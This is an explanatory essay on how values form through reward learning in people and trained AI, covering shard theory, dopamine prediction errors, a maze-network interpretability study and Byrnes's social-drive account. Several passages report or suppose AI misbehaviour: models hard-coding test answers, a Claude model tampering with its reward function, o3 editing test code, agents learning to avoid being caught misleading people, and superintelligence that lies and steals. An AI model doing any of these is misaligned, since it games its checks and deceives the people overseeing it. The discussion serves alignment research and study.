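# How values form in people and learning machines, and whether prosocial drives compound over time

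## The question and the terms it needs

Value formation is the process by which an agent (a person, another animal or a trained AI system) comes to want some things and avoid others. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers study it. Explanations usually combine inborn sources of reward, learning from consequences, imitation of others, and reflection, in which an agent examines and revises its own motives. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes and what kind of values result. Shard theory, for example, holds that an agent ends up with many separately learned influences on its behavior, each triggered by situations like those in which it was reinforced, rather than a single goal.

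One question is where an agent's motives come from, and another is whether its prosocial drives grow faster than its harmful ones. Prosocial drives are motives to help, share with, be fair to or cooperate with others. Harmful drives are motives that usually lead to injuring, exploiting or dominating them. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, claimed that basic intuitions such as fairness and cooperation "are cumulative in a way that our more destructive impulses often aren't". In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already made a different argument that altruistic values would probably gain influence. Testing these claims about growth requires an account of how a motive gets stronger and a definition of growth strict enough that a motive could fail to meet it.

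### Reward, learned value and credit

Reward is the signal, in a brain or a training program, that strengthens whatever computation preceded it. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. His law of effect holds that animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop actions that lead to unpleasant ones. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that grew out of this work, models this process as a loop, which Barto describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives some representation of the state of its environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state.

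The simplest learning rule for such an agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward an act brings, and corrects the estimate after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose a child shares a toy and gets a smile worth r = 1, with α = 0.1 and V starting at 0. The error is 1 for the first smile, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the third, so V rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. Because the error shrinks as the child's expectation rises, V takes 22 smiles to pass 0.9 and never passes 1. If the smiles stop (r = 0), the same rule shrinks V by a tenth each time the child shares.

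Rewards often come only after several steps. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes methods that update values at each step, before the final reward arrives. They replace r in the rule with the reward just received plus the estimated value of the state just reached, usually with a discount for delay. Suppose the child first notices that a friend has no toy, then hands one over and gets the smile. Without a discount, only handing over the toy gains value on the first pass, 0.1. On the second pass, noticing gains a tenth of that, 0.01, and on the third its value reaches 0.028. Over repeated passes, the steps that reliably come before a reward gain value too.

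Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the preceding computations a reward strengthens. Two learners can receive identical rewards and develop different motives. A child whom adults praise for returning a lost wallet might become more inclined to return property, to please adults, or to behave well when somebody is watching.

Animal experiments show how much earlier learning affects later learning. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue alongside the old one. The rats learned nothing about the new cue, an effect called blocking. In the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, all the cues present share one prediction error. If the old cue already predicts the whole reward, the error is zero, so the rats learn nothing about the new cue. If motives compete for credit as cues do (an assumption, though a natural one), approval that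 a child already expects for being obedient will do little to strengthen kindness as well.

The prediction error also has a plausible counterpart in the brain. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount how Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared this kind of learning rule with recordings from macaques in 1997. In those recordings, between 55 and 80% of the midbrain dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change their firing at a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. These responses match r − V, which is positive, zero and negative in the same three cases. Steinberg and colleagues later used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats did learn about the new cue. This is good evidence that the signal can cause learning rather than merely accompany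 it.

The fit is far from perfect. Dopamine release sometimes ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and dopamine also mediates some learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably either greatly improve the standard model or replace it.

Even α may not be constant. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone preceded a drop of sugar water. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this when trials were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Total training time was about the same, so the mice learned roughly ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times as far apart. The update rule therefore predicts fairly well which direction rewards push a learner, but it is a poor guide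 to how many rewards it takes to build a motive.

### Inborn drives, learned values and trained models

Learning of this kind needs some rewards that the agent did not have to learn. An innate drive is a source of such rewards, built in by genes or a designer. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, explains why evolution would produce innate drives. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving offspring and kin, but animals cannot learn from fitness directly because they cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime fitness. Genes can only build in rewards and punishments for things that correlated with fitness in the past, such as the pain of injured tissue or relief from hunger.

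Learned values then form on top. Sotala's preliminary hypothesis is that human values are concepts that abstract over situations that previously rewarded a person, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. Aversions can spread the same way. Someone who fears snakes turns down trips to the zoo, then grows anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

A value, or motive, in the everyday sense is a lasting influence on what an agent chooses. The number V is one way a learner might store such an influence, and the reward that shaped it is separate from both. For example, a man may keep a promise to a friend who died years ago, even though no one can thank him for it anymore.

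The distinction between innate and learned also matters for growth. An innate drive has much the same strength in every newborn, so it can last for millennia without growing. A learned value has to pass to each new person, so it can grow or disappear.

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, acquire whatever motives they have mainly in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, which is closer to imitation than to trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, people or automated graders score the results, and the program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many versions compare each score with the expected score, using the term r − V again. The designer's scoring rule has the role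 that innate drives have in an animal. The problem of credit assignment also arises, since the same high score may strengthen helpfulness or a knack for pleasing graders.

### What counts as compounding

A motive compounds when its present strength or share raises the amount by which it grows next. It grows by steady addition when it gains the same amount each period, whatever its current level, and it only persists when it survives without growing. The example below is a group that starts at 1% of a population. The compounding case uses the group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's, so 1 to 99 at the start), because a share that grew by 10% a period would pass 100% by period 49.

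| Periods elapsed | Persistence | Steady addition, 0.1 points a period | Compounding, odds up 10% a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 2% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 54% |
| 100 | 1% | 11% | 99% |

Addition and compounding would be hard to tell apart in a survey over the first ten periods, although they eventually produce very different results. A short record of improvement is therefore weak evidence of compounding. A better test is to give the group a one-off boost and track its lead. If the group starts at 2% instead of 1%, it is still one point ahead after 50 periods of steady addition. Under compounding, it reaches about 71% instead of 54%, a lead of about 16 points.

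The update rule for V fails this test. A child who starts at 0.1 instead of 0 is only 0.073 ahead after three smiles, and the gap keeps closing. Reward learning with a fixed supply of rewards saturates. For it to compound, a stronger motive has to bring more reward. Suppose the chance that the child shares at each opportunity equals V, and every act of sharing brings a smile. The average change in V per opportunity is αV(1 − V), because the child shares with probability V, and V rises by α(1 − V) when it does. With α = 0.1 and V starting at 0.01, the odds of sharing rise by 10 to 11% per opportunity, which nearly matches the compounding column of the table. At V = 0, though, the child never shares, so it never learns that sharing brings smiles. The first few acts have to come from an innate drive or an example to copy.

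This arithmetic applies to any motive. A child who grabs toys and enjoys having them also reaches V = 0.271 after three successes. The claim that prosocial drives accumulate therefore requires them to grow faster than harmful drives. Suppose kind and harmful groups each start at 1% of the population and both grow 10% a period relative to everyone else. After 50 periods each holds about 35%, so the balance between them has not changed. If the harmful group grows at 12% instead, the kind group still reaches about 23% by period 50, which would look like success to anyone tracking only kindness. But the harmful group has 57% by then, and by period 100 the kind group has fallen to 14%.

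Evidence that kindness spreads, or that kind people find it rewarding, shows little about whether kindness has an advantage over harmful behaviour unless someone measures both in the same setting. Headcounts can also mislead, because a group's influence is its size multiplied by the average influence of its members. A small faction that seizes power may have more influence than a large, peaceful majority. Any asymmetry between prosocial and harmful drives has to come from outside the update rule, for instance from which acts genes or other people reward, whom learners copy, or what a designer scores.

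### Where a drive might compound

A drive could strengthen itself in at least five settings, and success in one does not carry over to the others. For example, a woman's habit of generosity may grow stronger throughout her life, but if nobody copies her, the next generation will be no more generous than it would have been without her.

Within one learner, the loop works through the learner's actions, as with the child who shares more and so earns more smiles. A harmful loop can work the same way, since a bully who gets his way has more reason to bully again.

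A motive compounds under reflection if it influences how people revise their values in a way that strengthens the motive. Someone who cares a little about fairness may notice an unfair habit, drop it, and judge the next habit by a stricter standard. Widespread agreement may not show that reflection is already bringing people's values together in this way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people with very different worldviews agree on the worth of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these goods are useful for many different goals, so we can infer little from that agreement about what people ultimately want.

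The more people act on a motive, the more others see it and may adopt it. This is as true of rudeness as of courtesy. Upbringing, norms and institutions pass motives from one generation to the next. Children inherit innate drives but have to learn the rest, so a norm can compound only if each generation passes on at least as much as it received and the norm's current reach helps it spread further.

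Successive rounds of AI training are linked because developers use existing models to write and grade some of the material on which they train new ones. A slightly more considerate model might produce examples that make its successor more considerate still. But a grader that shares a flaw with the model it is grading is likely to let the flaw through, and the next round then starts with that flaw.

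## Values as many learned influences tied to situations

If credit assignment can give two children different motives from the same praise, it can also give one child several motives from a single kind of reward. Shard theory treats having several motives as the normal case. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out the theory in a 2022 essay, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, summarises it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. In its example, someone decides to visit a friend, the friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the visit. This forms a friendship-shard, a learned influence that inclines the person to spend time with the friend, especially when the friend is already nearby.

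Similar ideas came before shard theory. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives become "functionally autonomous", meaning that they outlast the needs they grew out of. For example, a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after he has made his money. Allport described the pattern but gave no learning rule that would produce it. Sotala came closer to one by proposing that people value the concepts under which their brains have grouped rewarding situations. As evidence that learners group situations this way, he pointed to an Atari-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Its internal representations placed game screens close together when they had similar expected rewards, even if the screens looked different. Shard theory adds an account of what triggers each learned influence and how several influences together determine one action.

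### From a taste of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner assume that the fine wiring of the cortex begins more or less at random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will sense next, and that inborn circuits deeper in the brain deliver rewards. Genes cannot build in a desire for juice pouches, because the place where a particular brain will store that concept isn't fixed in advance. But they can wire a reward to the taste of sugar in a hungry baby.

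Suppose such a baby happens to grab a pouch and sip from it. The sugar triggers the reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever computations led to the sip, such as one that moves her arm when a pouch is in the middle of her visual field. At this stage the baby has only a reflex, so she doesn't reach for a pouch that is behind her.

Later, the baby has a rough model of the room, including things she cannot see. One day she turns around, sees the pouch, and her old reflex gets her the juice. The reward now also strengthens turning around when she believes there is juice behind her. Value spreads backward here as it did in the toy-sharing example, but the trigger is now a belief about the room.

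Planning develops through the same process. The baby's brain constantly practises prediction, so she has already learned to predict what her movements will do. When she uses those predictions to choose a movement that should bring a juice pouch into view, a reward often follows, which strengthens the computation behind that choice. By now she also has influences that draw her towards friendly adults, toys and warmth. If she keeps switching between the juice and an adult, she gets neither, so she learns to settle on one course of action.

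Pope and Turner describe choosing between plans as bidding among learned influences. Each active influence adds support to plans whose predicted results resemble those that formed it, and the plan with the most support wins. Brains seem to have a similar mechanism. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain regions send competing signals for actions such as fleeing or tracking prey, and the striatum lets the strongest signal through to the muscles.

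*Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), written in a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that one reward produces many influences because inborn credit assignment is probably crude. Its example of a plausible rule strengthens every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds and was not already running just before. Such a rule also strengthens random twitches, but only a little over time, because twitches precede rewards no more often than they precede anything else. Computations that regularly accompany the reward keep getting stronger. The overview therefore predicts that a simple learner will come to pursue many correlates of its reward.

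Once an agent can foresee how an experience would change it, its present motives can affect which motives it has later. In the overview's example, someone turns down the best law school that accepted them because they expect it to feed a selfish streak they dislike. Their other motives weigh against going because they would act on those motives less afterward. The overview gives the same explanation for why most people who know how rewarding heroin is still avoid it. It describes large shards as negotiating and scheming against one another, which goes further than Pope and Turner, who think most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

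This can help a motive last, because a person strongly influenced by it today may avoid rewards that would strengthen competing motives. Selfish motives can last in the same way. A mostly selfish person could turn down a year of volunteering for fear of coming to care more about others.

Pope and Turner use the theory to explain why most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet few give the same sum to save a child far away. In their account, people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, so seeing a child activates the motive to help more strongly than reading a statistic does. They also use the theory to explain why people avoid the sweets aisle when they know that seeing sweets will tempt them. An agent with one fixed set of preferences would have no reason to avoid the aisle.

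Sotala describes an experiment that tests how visible rewards affect children's choices. Children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and they know they will receive the treats on the tray they do *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five anyway. A habit of reaching for the larger pile would produce this mistake, but so would weak impulse control with some other cause. The theory also fits most of Pope and Turner's examples well, but those examples were known before the theory existed, and rival accounts can explain them too.

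### Why reward need not be the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, also from 2022, builds on this account to argue that rewards usually strengthen computations about something other than reward. An agent trained by reinforcement learning therefore need not end up wanting reward itself, as an addict wants a drug, though many researchers expected it to. When the baby drank, her brain was tracking the juice pouch, so she came to want juice. If she could stimulate her sugar-reward circuit directly with a wire as an adult, her desire for juice would weigh against doing so, because she would then drink less juice.

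The argument has a definitional part and an empirical part. The first is that calling something a reward does not make it the agent's goal, which seems right. *Two Notions of a Goal* similarly distinguishes what learning optimises from what an agent aims at when it acts. The distinction is clear in an agent that has stopped training, since it still acts but no longer learns. It is harder to draw in people because they keep learning while they act.

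The claim that trained agents will not mainly pursue the reward signal is empirical. Turner made it for policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly after it acts. Other methods have an agent search ahead for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and such an agent does aim at reward in a fairly literal sense. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* recounts an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. People seem to combine both kinds of learning, adjusting their tendencies and searching ahead, which limits how much Turner's argument can show about them. Turner accepts that some people chase rewarding experiences for their own sake but expects such motives to be secondary in most agents.

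By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some took it as proof that models seek reward. Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that the phrase covers both specification gaming, where a model finds an unintended way to pass the tests, and reward optimisation, where a model would rather raise its reward number than do anything resembling the task. Turner thinks researchers have seen plenty of gaming and almost no reward optimisation. In one Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards tampering with its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

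That number is reassuring about tampering, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Turner concedes that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that researchers cannot reliably tell which one caused it. A reader who replied to his essay took a plausible middle position, based on the impression that OpenAI's o3 model wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, where tampering with the test code can count as solving it. Such a motive is tied to a situation, as shard theory predicts, but it is closer to the reward than to what the programmer wanted. Another reader doubted that the distinction matters much in practice, since a model in use usually has no reward number to seize.

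Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent learns about reward too late for it to become the main goal because training has already strengthened other aims. This order holds for a baby, who wants juice long before she hears of dopamine, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, although he still does not expect ordinary training alone to produce it.

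### The arithmetic of two habits

A small model shows what this kind of learning does to a kind habit and a harmful one that compete in the same situation. The learner can either help or harm. It stores one number, z, and helps with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the two-action case of softmax, a rule for turning scores into probabilities. Here z is the logarithm of the odds of helping, called the logit, so when z is 0, the learner helps half the time.

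After each act, a basic policy-gradient method changes z so as to make that act more likely, in proportion to the reward:

- after helping, z rises by α × r_help × (1 − p)
- after harming, z falls by α × r_harm × p

The learner helps with probability p and harms with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is

p × α × r_help × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × α × r_harm × p = αp(1 − p)(r_help − r_harm)

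If α = 0.5 and the reward is 1 for helping and 0.6 for harming, a learner that helps a fifth of the time gains 0.4 when it helps and loses 0.06 when it harms. Weighted by how often each happens, the average gain is 0.08 − 0.048 = 0.032.

| Chance of helping | Average change in z, helping pays 1 and harming 0.6 | Average change in z, rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.032 | −0.032 |
| 0.5 | +0.050 | −0.050 |
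| 0.9 | +0.018 | −0.018 |

Like V(1 − V) for the toy-sharing child, the factor p(1 − p) makes the habit compound at first and then level off, with the change coming when the learner helps half the time. If z moved by exactly its average every time, the learner would need about 475 opportunities to go from helping 1% of the time to 10%, but only 66 to go from 10% to 50%. It would then need another 66 to reach 90% and 475 more to reach 99%.

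The last factor, r_help − r_harm, sets the direction. The rule favours whichever act brings the larger reward, whether or not it is kind. Swapping the two rewards turns every gain for helping into an equal loss. Using the prediction error in place of the raw reward leaves the average unchanged, because only the difference between the two rewards matters.

Individual learners can differ greatly from the average. About one in six of those that start with a 20% chance of helping will harm ten times in a row, and because harming also brings some reward, their chance of helping will have dropped to 13%. If both acts bring the same reward, the average change in that chance is zero, and luck can leave a learner with either habit for a long time.

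In shard theory, each situation has, in effect, its own z. A child might start out helping half the time both at home, where helping brings a reward of 1 and grabbing 0.6, and in an unsupervised playground, where the rewards are reversed. After 66 opportunities in each place, the child on the average path helps 90% of the time at home and 10% in the playground. The parents would see kindness growing quickly at home, but across both places the child would still be helping half the time. Real situations overlap, so some of what the child learns in each place will probably carry over to the other. Evidence that a prosocial drive has grown in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the person as a whole until someone checks the other settings.

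### Cheese, corners and a network with two goals

The designers of an artificial agent can list every reward it has received, which nobody can do for a person. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, used this advantage to look for goals tied to particular situations. They examined a 3.5-million-parameter neural network that another team had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right, and the network earned a reward of 10 for reaching it. Pursuing the goal "go to the cheese" therefore earned the same reward as pursuing "go to the top right".

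When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes, went past it towards the top right corner in others, and occasionally reached neither. To find out whether the choice followed a pattern, they collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. They could predict the network's choice 82.4% of the time from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

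The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the length of the path. This supports shard theory better than the overall accuracy does. An agent with a single fixed goal, such as a preference for both cheese and corners with a penalty for each step, would also go for nearby cheese more often, but distance should affect its choice only through the number of steps. The straight-line effect looks like an influence triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

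The team next looked inside the network and, about halfway through, found 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like a coarse map of the maze. In eleven of them, the high values moved with the cheese. To check that these eleven channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, with a little other information.

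When the team set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in a cheese channel, to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and headed for the location that value represented. It was harder to steer the mouse to places far from its usual route to the top right. On small mazes, editing all eleven channels raised the average probability of each step along the direct path to the target from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so the network must have other cheese-related components that the team had not found.

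The two goals were also partly separable. Mini and colleagues computed how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference, the "cheese vector", while the network ran. This made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and the team could apply both edits at once without either interfering with the other. But the reverse edits had surprisingly little effect. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

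All this is good evidence that one reward can leave an agent with more than one goal, but weaker evidence about motives as such. The eleven channels may only hold the network's estimate of where the cheese is, in which case editing them changes a belief and not a desire. The training setup also made a second goal likely by always putting the cheese in the same area. Still, human upbringing has plenty of this kind of ambiguity, as with the child who was praised for returning a wallet.

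### How the theory could fail

Anyone can explain any behaviour after the fact by supposing a shard for it. Pope and Turner reply that the theory rules out influences with no history of reward. For example, it gives no reason to expect people to become timid near tall sunflowers, since hardly anyone has been rewarded for timidity there. This reply works when the history is known, but for most human habits it isn't, and a defender of the theory could suppose whatever childhood rewards would explain the habit. Pope and Turner also mention a pigeon experiment whose result seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk-cost fallacy (the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put in). They add that they may have applied the theory wrongly, but the same defence could be used against almost any awkward result.

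Trained agents allow a fairer test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and ran them for more than 10 million episodes to find out why earlier agents, given an ambiguous choice, had seemed to follow an object's colour rather than its shape. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel, that the choice of channel was arbitrary, and that retraining by nearly the same procedure could change the preference. These results fit the claim that reward does not determine what an agent will value, but they do not fit well with the prediction that simple learners pick up many correlates of reward. A rival view mentioned in the overview, that the agent learns a single correlate more or less at random, fits them at least as well.

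The theory's larger goal, according to the overview, is for researchers to eventually predict specific values from a schedule of rewards. These results also make that goal look harder to reach. If small accidents of training can change the outcome, researchers may at best be able to predict a range of likely values and how often each occurs. Defenders can fairly point out that they always expected early experiences to matter a great deal. The result is therefore compatible with the theory, but the theory is still no better at predicting which agent will prefer which colour.

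Long-range planning is harder to explain this way. A woman who saves for thirty years to buy a farm is not reacting to anything in front of her. Pope and Turner would answer that the "situation" that activates a shard is a mental one, so the thought of the farm can activate a shard in her as the sight of juice does in a baby. This extension is reasonable, but if any thought can count as a situation, it is difficult to say what behaviour would show that a motive does not depend on its situation.

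*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes an attempt to redirect a small reinforcement learning agent in an open-ended environment towards other goals by editing its internal values. The researcher could partly redirect immediate responses that depend on the agent's current goal, which the post calls goal-conditioned reflexes, but found no long-horizon reasoning that could be redirected in this way. The early stages of the juice story therefore have some experimental support, at least in small agents, while the step from reflexes to planning remains mostly a proposal. The agent may have been too small to develop long-horizon reasoning, or the method may have missed it, so the result does not show that larger agents lack it.

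One worry is that shard theory describes only simple learners. Adults copy people they admire, change their minds after an argument, and sometimes regret a remark years later although nothing new has punished them for it. The overview calls this delayed regret perhaps the theory's largest unsolved problem, because the crude reward circuits the theory relies on should not grow more sophisticated with age. It tentatively suggests that existing motives influence which memories a person revisits, and so which lessons get stronger, but describes this as underexplained. Pope and Turner likewise left imitation, culture and moral philosophy out of their first account. They can reply that even a motive someone picks up from a book has to hold up against later rewards. That is probably true of many motives, but it makes reward one filter among several and doesn't explain where the motives came from.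 Behavioural geneticists raise a related objection, that people partly inherit their differences in values.

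## Values built on inborn social drives

In shard theory's example of a friendship, a smile triggers a reward, but the example does not explain why. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has spent several years on that question. He thinks the brain has a reward function, an inborn rule for when to issue rewards, and that some of its terms concern other people. In his view, these terms are the main reason most people are not ruthless.

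Like Pope and Turner, Byrnes thinks that most of the brain learns from experience while a small inborn part issues the rewards. He places this inborn part, the steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Beliefs and desires change separately. When a woman hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, her beliefs change but her desires stay the same. When she tries a new hobby and enjoys it, the reward gives her a new desire.

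A reward for a friend's happiness is harder to build in than a reward for sugar, because the brain has to learn who its friends are and how happy they feel. Byrnes proposes that the brain starts with crude inborn detectors for faces, voices and touch. When these detect a person, the brain trains a predictor to recognise the same situation from other information. Later, the predictor can respond to just the thought of a person, and the steering system then issues a real reward or punishment. A similar mechanism would explain why someone who knows there is a big spider in the room does not relax when she shuts her eyes. Nobody has yet found the groups of cells that Byrnes proposes, so the anatomy is still a hypothesis.

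### What sympathy and approval teach

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes distinguishes four social rewards by whether you see another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. "Friend" here includes anyone you admire.

| | You think about how they feel | They are also thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their pain feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you |
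| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their pain feels good | Provocation reward: it feels good to upset them |

A rough formula covers all four:

reward = f × a × h

Here h is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and a is how strongly you react to them, which depends on how important they seem. The sign f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Byrnes describes these factors in words, and the formula simplifies his description.

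Suppose a woman sees a friend in pain. Because h is negative, she feels bad too. If she fetches a painkiller and the friend improves, she feels better too, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led her to help. After many such episodes, she wants the people around her to be well. Byrnes thinks sympathy reward also explains much of the appeal of general moral principles, such as that nobody should suffer.

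But she can also stop feeling bad without helping. She can look away, or she can persuade herself that the friend is fine, that he hardly matters, or that he has wronged her and deserves it. Any of these relieves her, as the painkiller did, so she may learn to do it more often. Byrnes thinks people often dehumanise others in this way. Stronger sympathy can make this more likely. Someone who would pick up one piece of litter in a park may leave if there is a heap of rubbish, and Byrnes suggests that people who find others' pain overwhelming shut it out for much the same reason.

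Acting on sympathy can do harm because sympathy responds to how others feel, which may differ from what they want. Byrnes's examples include the lobotomies that doctors once performed on unhappy patients. He worries that an AI with sympathy reward and nothing to balance it would strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

He expects approval reward to provide that balance, because most people would disapprove of such treatment. With this reward, you feel good if Zoe looks pleased while you talk to her and bad if she looks annoyed. You come to want her to like you, and then to want to do things she would like if she knew about them. Imagined reactions also bring rewards, so you can learn to take pride in keeping a promise that nobody will ever check.

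In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes guesses that approval reward fires thousands of times a day, and argues that it probably motivates much of what looks like long-term planning. Someone saving for a car gives up treats for a benefit months away, but he also enjoys telling his friends about the plan now.

What approval teaches depends on whom the learner admires. A boy will probably become proud of being honest if his friends admire honesty, but he may become proud of beating people up if they admire that instead. Approval can also teach someone only to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier to learn than being honest because other people react to what they see. He therefore puts more hope in virtues that grow out of something a person already enjoys. A girl who hates being confused may come to admire people who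 explain things clearly, and then take pride in explaining things clearly herself.

Approval less clearly explains why people punish others for breaking norms. One reader pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Approval could then keep the practice going but not start it. Byrnes replied that ordinary quarrels could start it. Two sisters who want different dinners get angry with each other, and onlookers learn that anger reveals what a person cares about. People can then use anger to show their values to those they admire. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, that people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning local rules, following them and punishing violators. If so, following norms may not depend on a wish for approval at all.

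A small calculation shows how inborn drives could change what a learner picks up from the same experiences. A child wants a toy that belongs to someone who is out of the room. Asking for it later brings a reward of 1. Taking it brings 1.5 if nobody notices and −2 if somebody does. If c is the chance of getting caught, taking the toy brings on average

1.5(1 − c) − 2c = 1.5 − 3.5c

This average is more than 1 whenever c is below about 14%, so a child without social drives learns to take the toy when the risk is that low. Now suppose the thought of the owner's distress subtracts 1 from the value of taking the toy. The average falls to 0.5 − 3.5c, which is always less than 1, so asking is better however small the risk. If the owner is an enemy, the thought of their distress adds 1, the average rises to 2.5 − 3.5c, and taking the toy is better at any risk below about 43%.

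The learning rule doesn't favour kindness, but inborn social drives could therefore do so towards people the learner sees as friends. They favour cruelty towards enemies by the same amount. Whether kindness gains overall depends partly on how many people each learner comes to see as friends, which is determined by experience rather than the circuit.

### Sculpting desires too little or too much

Even a good reward function can produce bad motives if learning follows it too closely or stops too early. Byrnes calls the process by which rewards shape desires "sculpting", and he discusses both dangers in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

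Every reward function that programmers write has mistakes and odd cases. The longer an agent learns, the better its desires match the function, mistakes included, a problem called over-sculpting. For example, if designers reward an AI whenever people give it positive feedback, a capable enough AI may discover that it can get more reward by kidnapping people's families and demanding praise.

If designers respond by no longer updating the agent's desires at some point while it keeps learning about the world, it will face new situations with desires that nothing has prepared for them. Suppose they fix "human flourishing" as its goal. When a new technology makes it unclear what counts as flourishing, a person can imagine the result and check her own reactions, which her inborn drives keep supplying. The AI has only the concept it had when the updates stopped, and it may extend that concept in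 a way nobody intended. Its fixed desires will also depend on accidents, such as which lessons came first.

Byrnes also doubts that stopping training at the right moment would help much. It would work if the agent first learned what its designers meant and only later learned to exploit their mistakes. But he expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed when they catch it, so the bad version would be there from the start.

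Humans seem to avoid the worst of both dangers at least some of the time. Byrnes imagines a godlike being offering him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away for any human ever to meet, and prevents 100,000 HIV infections. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know. An AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour would learn from a series of such bargains that harm is rewarded when nobody sees it.

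In 2025, Byrnes thought part of the answer was that the brain pauses some kinds of learning. The predictor that recognises people updates only when somebody is there, so a person does not gradually learn that absent people don't matter. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had overstated the link between such pauses and kindness. On their own, the pauses lead to things like phobias. For example, somebody who always flees from spiders never learns that the ones in her garden are harmless. The key point in the button story is that the reward responds to the person's belief about whether the aliens are happy, so secretly harming them still hurts him.

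That correction simplifies Byrnes's account but does not remove the trade-off. He now leans towards letting learning continue, as it does in people, and hopes that an AI with good motives would use its foresight to protect those motives.

### The argument for ruthless machines

Byrnes is much more pessimistic about AI that lacks social drives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he expects that unless someone invents a way to prevent it, artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its aims, and will not care whether anybody lives or dies.

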